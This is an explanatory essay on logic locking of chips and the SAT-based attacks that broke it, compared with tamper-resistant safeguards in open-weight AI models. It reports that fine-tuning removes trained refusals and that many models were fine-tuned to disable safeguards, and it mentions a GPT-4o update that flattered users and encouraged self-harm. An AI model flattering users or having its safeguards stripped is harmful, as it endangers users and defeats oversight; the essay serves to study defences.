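# What the breaking of circuit obfuscation predicts for tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight models

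## What chip locks and open-weight safeguards are meant to do

Logic locking is meant to protect a computer chip's design from the factory that makes it. The designer adds extra inputs to the circuit, which computes the right function only when those inputs carry a secret string of bits called the key. The factory never receives the key. Researchers have published such locks since 2008. From 2015 on, researchers repeatedly broke the locks, repaired them and broke the repaired versions, including some that their inventors had presented as provably secure.

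Developers of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a similar problem. They want a safeguard against dangerous uses to keep working even when people have a full copy of the model and can alter it freely. Whether the record of chip locks helps predict how such safeguards will fare depends first on what each kind of protection is meant to prevent and whom it is meant to stop.

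### Why designers hand over whole designs

Few chip companies can afford a factory (a foundry, or fab). *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of a cutting-edge one at upwards of $5 billion. In July 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would spend $265 billion on twelve American facilities, about $22 billion each, though the twelve include packaging plants. Most chip companies therefore only design chips. *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, counts roughly 1,350 of these "fabless" firms, including Qualcomm and Broadcom. Their orders go to very few foundries. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for foundries that only make other companies' chips in the second quarter, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market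 share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

The foundry receives the chip's layout, a geometric blueprint of every layer. From the layout it can recover the netlist, the full list of the circuit's gates and the wires between them. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, such as AND, OR or NOT, so the netlist fully describes what the chip computes, like a compiled program. A customer can also get the netlist, with more work, by opening a finished chip, photographing it layer by layer and reconstructing the circuit. Some companies sell this as a service.

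*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) distinguishes between overproduction, where a dishonest foundry makes surplus chips and sells them, and piracy, where it takes the design itself and uses it or sells it to a competitor. A lock stops overproduction if the surplus chips don't work. Piracy is harder to stop because the thief doesn't need the key if they can cut the lock out of the netlist and recover the original circuit.

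### How EPIC locks a circuit

Most later work descends from the scheme in *EPIC*, short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits" (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008). Its building block is the XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One input receives a signal and the other receives a key bit. The gate passes the signal through unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips it if the key bit is 1.

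The designer first generates a random key. For each 0 in the key, EPIC cuts a randomly chosen wire and inserts an XOR gate. For each 1, it replaces an existing inverter with an XOR gate. With the right key, every XOR gate behaves like the wire or inverter it replaced. If EPIC only cut wires, the right key would be all zeros and an attacker would have nothing to guess. The designer can also use XNOR gates, which act as a wire when the key bit is 1 and as an inverter when it is 0, and can move inversions into the neighbouring logic, so that a gate's type no longer reveals its key bit.

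El Massad and colleagues work through a circuit with three inputs, A, B and C, that outputs 1 when A and B are not both 1 and at least one of B and C is. It has four gates: a NAND (the opposite of AND) on A and B, an inverter after it, a NOR (the opposite of OR) on B and C, and a final NOR that joins the two branches. To lock it with the key 10, they replace the inverter with an XOR gate on the first key bit, and the wire between the two NOR gates with an XOR gate on the second. Working out the output for every input and every key gives this:

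| A B C | Key 10 (correct) | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The keys 00 and 11 each corrupt six of the eight outputs, and 01 corrupts four. A wrongly keyed circuit's output corruption is the share of inputs on which it errs, which here averages two thirds. El Massad and colleagues formally define a locked circuit as one that matches the original on every input under the correct key and differs from it on at least one input under any other key. The second condition is weak, because a wrongly keyed circuit that erred on only one input out of billions would satisfy it, and such a chip could still be sold.

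All chips of one design share the same key, so the designer needs a way to activate them without revealing it. EPIC does this with public-key cryptography, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe. When first powered on, each chip generates its own public and private keys. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the common key, signs the result and sends it back. Only that chip can decrypt the message, so it can't be used to activate any other. The chip then stores the common key in memory that is assumed to be unreadable from outside.

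### Locking, encryption and obfuscation

The literature also calls this technique "logic encryption" and "logic obfuscation", but the names have different meanings. Plaza and Markov, who is one of EPIC's inventors, distinguish the three terms in an appendix to their 2014 paper, *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*. In their usage, locking preserves an object's structure but makes it unusable until someone unlocks it. Obfuscation preserves function but makes the structure unintelligible, usually permanently. Encryption applies to data and preserves neither structure nor function until someone decrypts it.

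By these definitions, EPIC is a lock. It is not encryption, because the foundry must see the circuit to build it. An attacker who reads a locked netlist sees nearly all of the original gates in nearly their original places, and lacks only the key bits, at most a few hundred, that set how the key gates behave. EPIC is also not obfuscation in the strict sense, because what a locked circuit computes depends on the key. People still use "circuit obfuscation" loosely as a general name for hiding what a circuit does from someone who holds it.

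### The two standard attackers

Research on logic locking mostly assumes one of two attackers. Both have the locked netlist and can simulate it with any key they like. The "oracle-less" attacker has only the netlist. The "oracle-guided" attacker also has a working chip, bought on the open market after the designer activated it, and can apply any input to it and read the correct output. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) measures this second attacker's progress by counting the keys that remain possible. A $k$-bit key has $2^k$ candidates at the start, and each output from the chip rules out every candidate that would have produced a different one. The SAT attack, which broke EPIC and its early successors, is a fast way of choosing which inputs to try. Both models assume that the attacker cannot open the chip and probe the key directly, and the whole field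 relies heavily on this assumption.

Which attacker is realistic depends on the chip. El Massad and colleagues point out that a foundry can't buy a working copy of a chip made for a government agency, or of any chip on its first production run, which may be when its designer most wants protection. They showed that an attacker can check a guessed key using the netlist alone, which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov had maintained was impossible. Take the key 00 in the example above, which turns the circuit into a plain AND of A and B. Design software that economises on gates would build that function from a NAND and an inverter, and locking it with two key bits can add only two XOR or XNOR gates. The locked netlist contains two NOR gates, so 00 can't be the key. A refined version of this reasoning recovered a significant fraction of the key bits on eight large benchmark circuits, without a working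 chip.

The distinction between the two attackers is also blurred, because a foundry that tests chips needs test inputs and their correct outputs, and those pairs act as a small oracle. Plaza and Markov used them in a simple attack that starts from a random key, flips one bit at a time, and keeps each flip that reduces the number of wrong output bits. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from a new random key. On ten benchmark circuits with 32 key gates each, the attack always found a working key, typically after about a thousand tries out of 4.3 billion possible keys. With 128 key gates, it unlocked only four of the ten circuits in at least one of four runs. The attack works because a nearly right key tends to give nearly right outputs, so high output corruption, which is desirable in a lock for other reasons, can help the attacker search.

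EPIC's inventors still saw value in it despite this. Someone who learns the common key can read the design, but each surplus chip still needs a message encrypted for it, and bypassing that requirement means altering the masks the foundry uses to print the chip. Plaza and Markov wrote that, with several layers of protection, "viewing it as either secure or defeated would be misleading". They describe the goal as making physical tampering unprofitable and computational attacks infeasible, and they acknowledge that hardly any defence exists against an attacker who can reverse-engineer, alter and replicate any chip.

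### Open weights and the people who hold them

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, and open-weight if the developer publishes the file. Anyone with sufficient hardware can run, study and change an open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) see benefits in publishing weights, which spreads control over the technology more widely and lets outsiders do safety research on models close to the frontier, as they did after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

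In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the lag at 6 to 12 months. The strongest closed models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers have reported that these models are approaching critical risk thresholds, and with a lag this short, open-weight models could soon cross them too.

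Developers of closed models train them to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that filter their inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use them, and cut off those who break the rules. Most of these protections disappear once the weights are public. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think that can be very valuable, but users can choose not to run it. No one can centrally monitor what people do on their own machines.

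Trained refusals travel with the model because they are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and people often do it for harmless reasons, such as adapting a general model to a company's documents. Casper and colleagues report that even fine-tuning with no bad intent can bring back harmful behaviour, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

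That effort is the usual measure of tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard holds when someone alters the model's weights or internal activations. Increasing that effort is a more modest goal than that of chip locks, whose designers wanted finding the key to be computationally infeasible, though it partly resembles EPIC's aim of making physical tampering unprofitable. Researchers have tried to achieve it by training safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, building models that break or fail to learn when someone retrains them, hiding a capability behind a password, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

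### What the two problems share

The foundry receives every gate in a locked chip's design, including the gates that form the lock, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model receives every weight, including those that carry the safeguard. The chip designer withholds the key, but a developer who relies on trained refusals withholds nothing.

An attacker who has a chip's netlist or a model's weights can work offline for as long as they have money and patience. Nobody can lock them out while they simulate the netlist or retrain the model. By contrast, a bank can block a card after three wrong PINs, and the operator of a closed model can suspend a user who keeps probing for weaknesses. An offline attacker whose attempt fails loses some computing time and can try something else on an untouched copy.

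The defender also cannot take back what has been released. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and could not have been withdrawn from people who already had it. A chip designer is in much the same position after handing over the layout. Later chips can have better locks and later models better safeguards, but those already released remain exposed to any attack invented afterward.

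One successful attack is also enough for many people, because a recovered netlist and a model stripped of its safeguards are both files that others can use without the skill needed to make them. EPIC's activation messages slow this down for surplus chips, since each chip still needs its own message or a change to the masks. They don't protect a stolen design, and an open-weight model has no activation step.

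## How the SAT attack finds a working key

Between 2008 and 2015, much of the research on logic locking was about where in a circuit to put the key gates. EPIC placed them at random. Later schemes placed them more carefully, and their designers assumed that a long key would leave an attacker with too many candidates to search. In 2015, two groups showed that the search is usually short.

### Where the early locks put their gates

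Random placement often leaves single key bits exposed. Rajendran, Pino and colleagues showed in *Security analysis of logic obfuscation* (2012) that an attacker with a working chip can look for an input for which one of the outputs depends on only one unknown key bit. The chip's output for that input reveals the bit. The attacker then moves on to the next bit, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key. Guin and Subramanyan point out in their tutorial *Logic Locking* (2019) that software for finding such inputs already existed. Chip makers use it to find inputs that reveal whether a manufacturing defect has stuck a wire at 0 or 1, and it can find inputs that reveal a key bit in the same way.

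To remedy this, Rajendran and colleagues proposed making the key gates interfere with one another, so that no input exposes one key bit unless the attacker already knows others. Later papers call this strong logic locking. The two-bit circuit in the previous section, which El Massad and colleagues locked with the key 10, happens to have this property. Both key gates feed the final NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 0. The first key bit can therefore affect the output only while the other branch carries a 0, which depends on the second key bit.

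Other researchers worked on making wrong keys corrupt the output. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014), found that when the extra gates are placed at random, a wrong key may have no effect on the output because the rest of the circuit masks the error. They used a fault simulator, a program that calculates how far a defect's effects spread, to find places where a wrong key bit would do the most damage. They wanted a wrong key to flip half of the output bits, and they achieved this with fewer extra gates than random placement needed. Pearce (2026), who teaches the method in a university course on hardware security, explains that the attacker's uncertainty, or entropy, is greatest at 50%. If a wrong key flipped every output bit, the attacker could flip them all back.

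Careful placement did not come with a proof that the key was hard to find. The Air Force Research Laboratory report relies on the claim that with enough key gates it becomes "computationally infeasible for an attacker to determine the secret key". The claim assumes that the attacker tries keys one at a time and that each wrong guess rules out only that key. Under those assumptions, an attacker testing a billion keys per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try all of the roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values of a 128-bit key. The report also assumes that the foundry has no correct input-output pairs, which stops being true once the chip is on sale.

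According to Shamsi, Li and colleagues' survey *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks*, some early papers made a more technical argument, which equated finding the key with solving an equation between the locked circuit and the original one. That problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time. Shamsi and colleagues object that the attacker is solving a different problem, because the attacker has a chip that returns correct outputs on request but doesn't have the original circuit's equation. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest instances, and the circuits engineers build may be much easier.

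### Turning a circuit into a formula

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, but Guin and Subramanyan note that solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables. Chip designers routinely use these solvers to check that two versions of a circuit compute the same function.

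To describe a circuit to a solver, one introduces a variable for every wire and writes down, for every gate, a few short conditions that tie its output to its inputs. For an OR gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $d$, the conditions are

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot d) \land (\lnot a \lor d) \land (\lnot b \lor d).$$

The first bracket rules out $d = 1$ when both inputs are 0, and the other two force $d$ to be 1 when either input is 1. Combining the conditions for all the gates gives a formula that describes the whole circuit and grows only in proportion to the size of the netlist. The key bits are also variables in this formula. An attacker can fill in an input and the output that a working chip gave for it, then have the solver return a key that fits.

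This suggests a crude attack in which the attacker queries the chip on many random inputs, then looks for a key that fits all the answers. Guin and Subramanyan give two reasons why it fails. Some inputs are useless because every key gives the same output on them. Worse, two keys that agree on all the inputs so far may still differ on the next one, so the attacker can't tell when to stop.

### The attack step by step

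Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, dealt with both difficulties by letting the solver choose the inputs. $C(X, K)$ denotes the output of the locked circuit on input $X$ with key $K$. The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked circuit. They share the input $X$ but have separate keys, $K_1$ and $K_2$. The solver looks for values that make the outputs differ, $C(X, K_1) \neq C(X, K_2)$. An $X$ that does this is a distinguishing input.
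2. The attacker applies this $X$ to the working chip, the oracle, and records the correct output $Y$.
3. With $X$ and $Y$ now fixed, the attacker adds the conditions $C(X, K_1) = Y$ and $C(X, K_2) = Y$ to the formula. From here on, the solver can propose only keys that agree with the chip on this input.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no distinguishing input is left, and then asks it for any key that meets all the conditions so far.

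In every round, the solver proposes two keys that give different outputs, so at least one is wrong and the chip's output rules it out. Usually that output also rules out many keys the solver never proposed. The number of keys is finite, so the process must end.

The key the solver returns, $K'$, must work. The designer's key, $K^*$, meets every condition because the answers came from a chip that contains it, and $K'$ does too because the solver was required to find a key that does. If $K'$ gave a wrong output on some input, that input would distinguish it from $K^*$, and the solver has just proved that no distinguishing input remains. $K'$ is therefore correct on every input, including the vast majority that the attacker never tried. It may still differ from $K^*$, because different keys can have the same effect, as the key bits 00 and 11 do when a wire passes through two XOR key gates in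 a row.

The SAT attack uses the logic of the netlist to turn each answer into a condition that the whole key must meet. So, unlike Plaza and Markov's bit-flipping search, it doesn't need nearly right keys to give nearly right outputs.

El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara had presented essentially the same method three months earlier, in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), against a related defence. Camouflaged gates look alike under a microscope, so someone who photographs a chip can't tell, for example, a NAND from a NOR. An unknown gate type can be written as one or more unknown key bits, which makes identifying the gates nearly the same problem as finding a key. Earlier work had concluded that camouflaging a small number of well-chosen gates would make an attack take several thousand years. On the same benchmark circuits, with gates chosen in the same way, the new attack took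 minutes. El Massad and his co-authors also proved that, of the two problems their attack gives the solver, one is NP-complete and the other is co-NP-complete. The attacker's problem is therefore hard in the worst case, but their benchmarks were far from the worst case.

### The attack on a two-bit lock

The designer of the circuit with the key 10 wants it to compute

$$f = (\lnot A \lor \lnot B) \land (B \lor C).$$

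The wrong keys 00, 01 and 11 turn this into "A and B", a constant 0 and "not B and not C".

Suppose the solver returns the keys 10 and 00 and the input A=0, B=1, C=0. The circuit outputs 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so this is a distinguishing input. The attacker tries it on the working chip, which outputs 1. On this input the NAND gate gives 1 and the first NOR gate gives 0. The key gates turn these values into $\lnot k_1$ and $k_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two key bits. The final NOR gate outputs 1 only if both are 0, so $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$. This query rules out all three wrong keys. In the next round both copies of the circuit must have the key 10, so the solver reports that no distinguishing input exists and the attack ends.

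The choice of 010 was lucky. With inputs written in the order ABC, 001, 011 and 101 would have worked as well, but each of the other four removes only one wrong key. If the solver begins with 000, the chip outputs 0, and the attacker learns only that $k_1$ and $k_2$ are not both 1, which removes 11. If the solver then picks 110, the chip again outputs 0, which removes 00. The remaining keys, 10 and 01, differ only on the four good inputs, so the solver must pick one of those inputs for the third query, which removes the last wrong key.

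Interference between the key gates stops an attacker from reading the key one bit at a time, but it gave no protection here because the solver can work out both bits together.

### What the 2015 tests found

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on six published locking proposals and found all six vulnerable. They unlocked 418 of 441 locked circuits, or 95%. They also wrote a "partial-break" algorithm that can recover some key bits when the full attack fails. According to Guin and Subramanyan, the attack broke every lock then known for combinational circuits, which are circuits without memory. It worked whether the gates had been placed at random, by interference or by fault analysis, so seven years of work on where to put the gates had done little to stop an attacker with a working chip.

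El Massad and colleagues report that relatively few queries were enough even for 128-bit keys, which would take $10^{22}$ years to search by brute force. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo write that SAT attacks can reveal a key in seconds, but that researchers typically judge both attacks and defences on small benchmark circuits.

### Why so few queries are enough

Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, examined the information the solver gets from each answer. They attacked six standard benchmark circuits locked with interfering key gates. They then extracted each circuit's largest "cone" (a cone is the part that feeds a single output) and attacked it alone.

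| Circuit | Outputs | Key bits, whole circuit | Rounds | Key bits, largest cone | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 7 | 80 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| c880 | 32 | 192 | 76 | 50 | 80 |
| c1355 | 32 | 137 | 29 | 17 | 33 |
| c1908 | 25 | 220 | 110 | 92 | 123 |
| c3540 | 22 | 167 | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| c5315 | 123 | 231 | 55 | 78 | 60 |

Every answer from the chip amounts to an equation between key bits. Zhong and Guin show this on a small circuit that outputs 1 only when all four of its inputs are 1, locked with the three-bit key 001. Numbering the key bits from zero, the chip's answer to the first query gives

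$$\lnot k_0 = \lnot k_1 \land k_2.$$

For each choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$, this determines $k_0$, so four of the eight possible keys remain. The second answer gives another equation and leaves two keys, and the third leaves one. If every answer halved the candidates, finding an $n$-bit key would take $n$ queries. Doubling the length of the key would only double the number of queries, whereas it squares the number of keys that a brute-force search must try.

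In real circuits, a query can remove more or less than half of the remaining keys. Most circuits have many outputs, so a single query gives several equations at once. This is why the 192 key bits of c880 took fewer rounds to find than the 50 key bits in its largest cone. With only one output to observe, the attacker needed 80 rounds for those 50 bits, so the average query removed less than half of the remaining keys.

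How much an answer reveals also depends on the gates near the output. If an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs must be 0, so the attacker gets a separate equation for the key bits that feed each input. An AND gate that outputs 1 reveals just as much, because both of its inputs must be 1. But if an OR gate outputs 1, three combinations of inputs are still possible. In one of Zhong and Guin's examples, with four key bits and an OR gate at the output, the chip's first answer was 1, which ruled out only two of the 15 wrong keys, and its second was 0, which ruled out the other 13.

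The number of rounds is erratic because the solver doesn't look for the most informative inputs. In one cone of c432, a 76-bit key took 138 rounds, and adding one more key bit reduced that to 98. Across the nine cones that Zhong and Guin tested with steadily longer keys, however, the number of rounds grew roughly linearly overall. This result comes from particular circuits with XOR and XNOR key gates, and some other locks behave differently.

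Key length protects little in other designs as well. Shamsi and colleagues replaced gates in the c432 circuit with lookup tables, small memories that store an output for every combination of inputs. The contents of the tables are the key. With 32 six-input tables, the key was 2,048 bits long, and the attack needed 257 queries and 2.6 seconds to find a working one.

Shamsi and colleagues treat the attack as learning a function from examples. An attacker who knew nothing about the circuit would have to consider every function it might compute, and each query would reveal the output for only one input. The locked netlist narrows these functions to the ones that some key can produce. They share most of their gates, so a single answer constrains many of them at once. A large programmable block with no fixed function would be much harder to learn, but Shamsi and colleagues cite estimates that programmable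 chips take about 30 times the area of ordinary logic and use ten times the power.

### Where the attack struggles

The most resistant circuit in the 2015 tests, c2670, was small. Guin and Subramanyan attribute its resistance to a tree of AND gates in the circuit. If every input to such a tree first passes through its own key gate, the tree outputs 1 on exactly one input pattern, which is set by the key. A query that returns 0 then rules out only one key. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the tree, so the attack is hardly better than brute force. Designers of later locks deliberately added trees like this.

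Multipliers cause a different problem, which is that the attack needs few queries but the solver runs slowly. According to Zhong and Guin, Subramanyan and colleagues left the benchmark multiplier c6288 out of their analysis for this reason. When Zhong and Guin locked its largest cone with 55 key bits, the solver needed 45 queries and about 20 minutes. It spent 95% of that time on the final step, proving that no distinguishing input was left. With a single key bit, the final step took 86 of the attack's 86.4 seconds.

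This is a weak defence in practice, because the attacker's conditions already exclude every wrong key by the time the final step begins. An attacker who stopped there could take any key that met the conditions and it would work, though they would have no proof that it did. Zhong and Guin suggest that a future lock should make every distinguishing input as hard to find as that last proof, so that the solver gets stuck before it has ruled out any wrong keys.

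Solving times are an unreliable measure of security. *Benchmarking the Capabilities and Limitations of SAT Solvers in Defeating Obfuscation Schemes* (2018) found that they vary widely from one solver to another. Testing with one solver may confirm that a lock gets harder to break as its designer enlarges it, but how quickly it gets harder depends on the solver. On extremely large circuits and very difficult locks, a solver may run out of memory before it runs out of time, and Lingeling, which used memory most efficiently, did best on those. A report that a lock held out for a day therefore applies only to the solver and machine used in the test.

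The SAT attack needs a working chip. Without one, a solver can still find inputs on which two keys disagree, but the attacker can't learn which key is right. This protects chips that nobody can buy, unless the netlist itself reveals the key. Guin and Subramanyan illustrate this with a deliberately bad lock that inserts AND and OR gates instead of XOR gates. An AND gate passes a signal through unchanged only if its other input is 1, and an OR gate only if it is 0, so the type of each key gate reveals its key bit. More recent attacks use machine learning to find subtler traces that the locking software leaves in a netlist. According to *Red Teaming Methodology for Design Obfuscation* (2025), these mostly target simple schemes that insert XOR gates, XNOR gates or multiplexers, which the SAT attack already breaks.

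The attack as Subramanyan and colleagues described it also assumes a circuit without memory. Most chips have memory elements called flip-flops, so their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. Attackers usually get around this through the scan chain, a connection that chip makers build in for testing, which lets a tester load any values into the flip-flops and read them out. With full scan access, each flip-flop acts as one more input and one more output, so an attacker can treat the logic between them as a circuit without memory.

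*Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) addresses the case where the attacker can't use the scan chain. The attacker sees the internal state only through its effect on later outputs, and has to find sequences of inputs that make two candidates produce different outputs. The solver's formula needs another copy of the circuit for every clock cycle in the sequence. *KC2*, a later paper that presents a faster version, notes that the first implementation of this kind of attack took drastically longer than attacks on circuits without memory. Blocking access to the scan chain therefore slows an attacker down, but the foundry and the assembly plant still need some way to test the chips.

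## Locks built to resist the SAT attack

In 2016, two groups published locks with deliberately added AND trees like the one in the c2670 circuit, so that each output from the working chip would rule out only a tiny fraction of the wrong keys. By the end of 2017, other researchers had found several ways around both.

### SARLock with a three-bit key

*SARLock* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2016) describes a lock that adds a comparator to the circuit to flip its output when the input equals the key. Other gates, with the correct key wired into them, cancel the flip if the key is correct. A wrong key therefore gives a wrong output on exactly one input, the one that matches it.

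The table below shows the three-input circuit from the previous sections, locked this way with 110 as the correct key. Each row is an input, written in the order ABC, and wrong outputs are in bold.

| Input | Key 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 (correct) | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
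| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Only the input 000 can rule out the key 000, only 001 can rule out 001, and so on. The SAT attack therefore needs seven queries to remove the seven wrong keys, whereas it needed between one and three for the two-bit XOR lock on the same circuit. For a $k$-bit key the number is $2^k - 1$. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) gives this as the worst case for the attack.

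With a 64-bit key, the attack would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ queries. At a million queries per second, far faster than any solver works, it would take about 585,000 years.

But a chip with a wrong 64-bit key also errs on only one input in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If it processed a billion random inputs per second, it would err about once in 585 years. A foundry could load its surplus chips with any key and sell them. Because the failing input is the same as the key, the foundry could even choose a key that matches an input customers never use. SARLock still meets El Massad and colleagues' definition of a locked circuit.

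### Anti-SAT

In *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, Xie and Srivastava (2016) reached a similar result without wiring the correct key into the circuit. Their Anti-SAT block has two halves, each with its own $n$-bit key, and each half XORs the input with its key bit by bit. The first half feeds the XORed bits into a large AND gate, and the second feeds them into a large NAND gate. A final AND gate combines the outputs of the two halves and flips a wire in the original circuit when it outputs 1.

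Any pair of equal keys unlocks the chip, because the AND and NAND gates then always give opposite outputs and the final gate always outputs 0. If the keys differ, the final gate outputs 1 on exactly one input.

In *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking*, Zhou and Zhang (2021) count the keys for a block with four inputs and eight key bits. Of the 256 possible keys, 16 are correct and 240 are wrong. Each query rules out 15 wrong keys, and no two queries rule out the same one, so the attack must try all 16 inputs. With $n$ inputs, it must try all $2^n$. Xie and Srivastava proved that the number of rounds grows exponentially with the length of the key, and concluded that their block made the SAT attack computationally infeasible.

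### The trade-off between SAT resilience and output corruption

Both locks resist the attack because their wrong keys give wrong outputs for so few inputs. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) explains the connection with a counting argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every input and a column for every wrong key, where a cell is marked if the key gives a wrong output for that input. The average share of marked cells in a column is the lock's output corruption, and the average share in a row is the fraction of wrong keys that a typical query can rule out. These averages are equal because both are the share of marked cells in the whole table.

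If each query removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the wrong keys on average, with some overlap between queries, the attack should need at least $1/\gamma$ queries. The two-bit XOR lock has 16 marks in 24 cells, so $\gamma = 2/3$ and the minimum is 1.5 queries. The SARLock table has seven marks in 56 cells, so $\gamma = 1/8$ and the minimum is eight. The attack actually needs seven, because the solver never picks the row without marks, so the formula is only approximate for small circuits. To guarantee $2^{64}$ queries this way, a designer must lower the average corruption $\gamma$ to $2^{-64}$.

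Liu and colleagues call this trade-off universal, but their theorem gives only a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a lock that corrupts many outputs and still takes many queries. The case against such a lock depends on how often each wrong key errs. If every wrong key errs on half of all inputs, each random query removes about half of the remaining wrong keys, and about 65 queries would be enough for a 64-bit key. A wrong key that survives many random queries is therefore very likely one that rarely errs. Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) later treated this limit formally in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*.

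Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2018), in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, present a lock that lets the designer choose a point on this trade-off. They replace some of the AND gates in the comparator's tree with other gates, so that each wrong key gives wrong outputs on more inputs. If all 32 gates in the first layer of a 64-input tree become OR gates, a wrong key gives wrong outputs on about one input in 10,000, and the guaranteed number of queries falls from $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ to about 10,000.

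Liu and colleagues measured how this affects software by simulating an 80386 processor whose multiplier was locked with SFLL, a later lock with an adjustable error rate. To noticeably reduce the accuracy of the most error-tolerant machine learning programs, they had to weaken the lock until the SAT attack could break it in about 1,000 rounds or fewer, which takes minutes.

Two later designs are meant to avoid the trade-off by spreading errors unevenly across the wrong keys. In Zhou and Zhang's design, most wrong keys cause errors often, but for every input there is one wrong key that only that input can rule out. The SAT attack still has to try every input, and average corruption rises. But each of those keys causes an error on only one input, so an attacker who ends up with one of them has a nearly perfect chip.

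Liu and colleagues instead concentrate the errors on a few "critical" inputs that matter most to the software, and every wrong key causes an error on at least one of them. They calculate that with $m$ critical inputs the attack takes $(2^n + m)/2$ rounds on average, assuming the solver picks its inputs at random. Together, the critical inputs rule out every wrong key, so an attacker who could identify them would need only $m$ queries.

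### Why stacking two locks did not help

The designers of most of these locks knew that wrong keys caused too few errors, so they proposed adding a conventional XOR lock to the same circuit. They expected the XOR gates to corrupt the outputs and the new lock to force the SAT attack to make many queries.

The small circuit shows why this fails. Suppose it has the two-bit XOR lock with the key 10 and the three-bit SARLock with the key 110, which gives 32 possible key combinations. The attacker queries 010 and the chip outputs 1. This leaves seven combinations with the correct XOR key and three with a wrong one, which survive because the SARLock key 010 flips their wrong output back to the right one. The attacker then queries 001 and the chip again outputs 1, which rules out those three and one more SARLock key.

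After two queries the attacker knows the XOR key. Six SARLock keys remain, and proving which is correct would take five more queries. But each of the six gives the right output on at least seven of the eight inputs, so an attacker who doesn't need a perfect chip can stop and choose any of them. With 64 bits, the remaining error would be negligible, and stopping early would avoid an enormous number of queries.

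The wrong keys that take long to remove are different from the ones that corrupt the output. Almost any query helps against the XOR lock, so the solver solves it much as if SARLock were absent.

In *Appsat*, Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build an attack. They observed that the new defences all assumed an attacker who needs a perfect copy. Their attack, AppSAT, runs the ordinary SAT attack but pauses at intervals to test a key that fits the answers so far. In the version published in 2018, it pauses every 12 rounds and tries the key on 50 random inputs. Any input on which the key fails becomes a new condition for the solver. When the error rate has stayed low for several checks in a row, the attack stops and returns the key.

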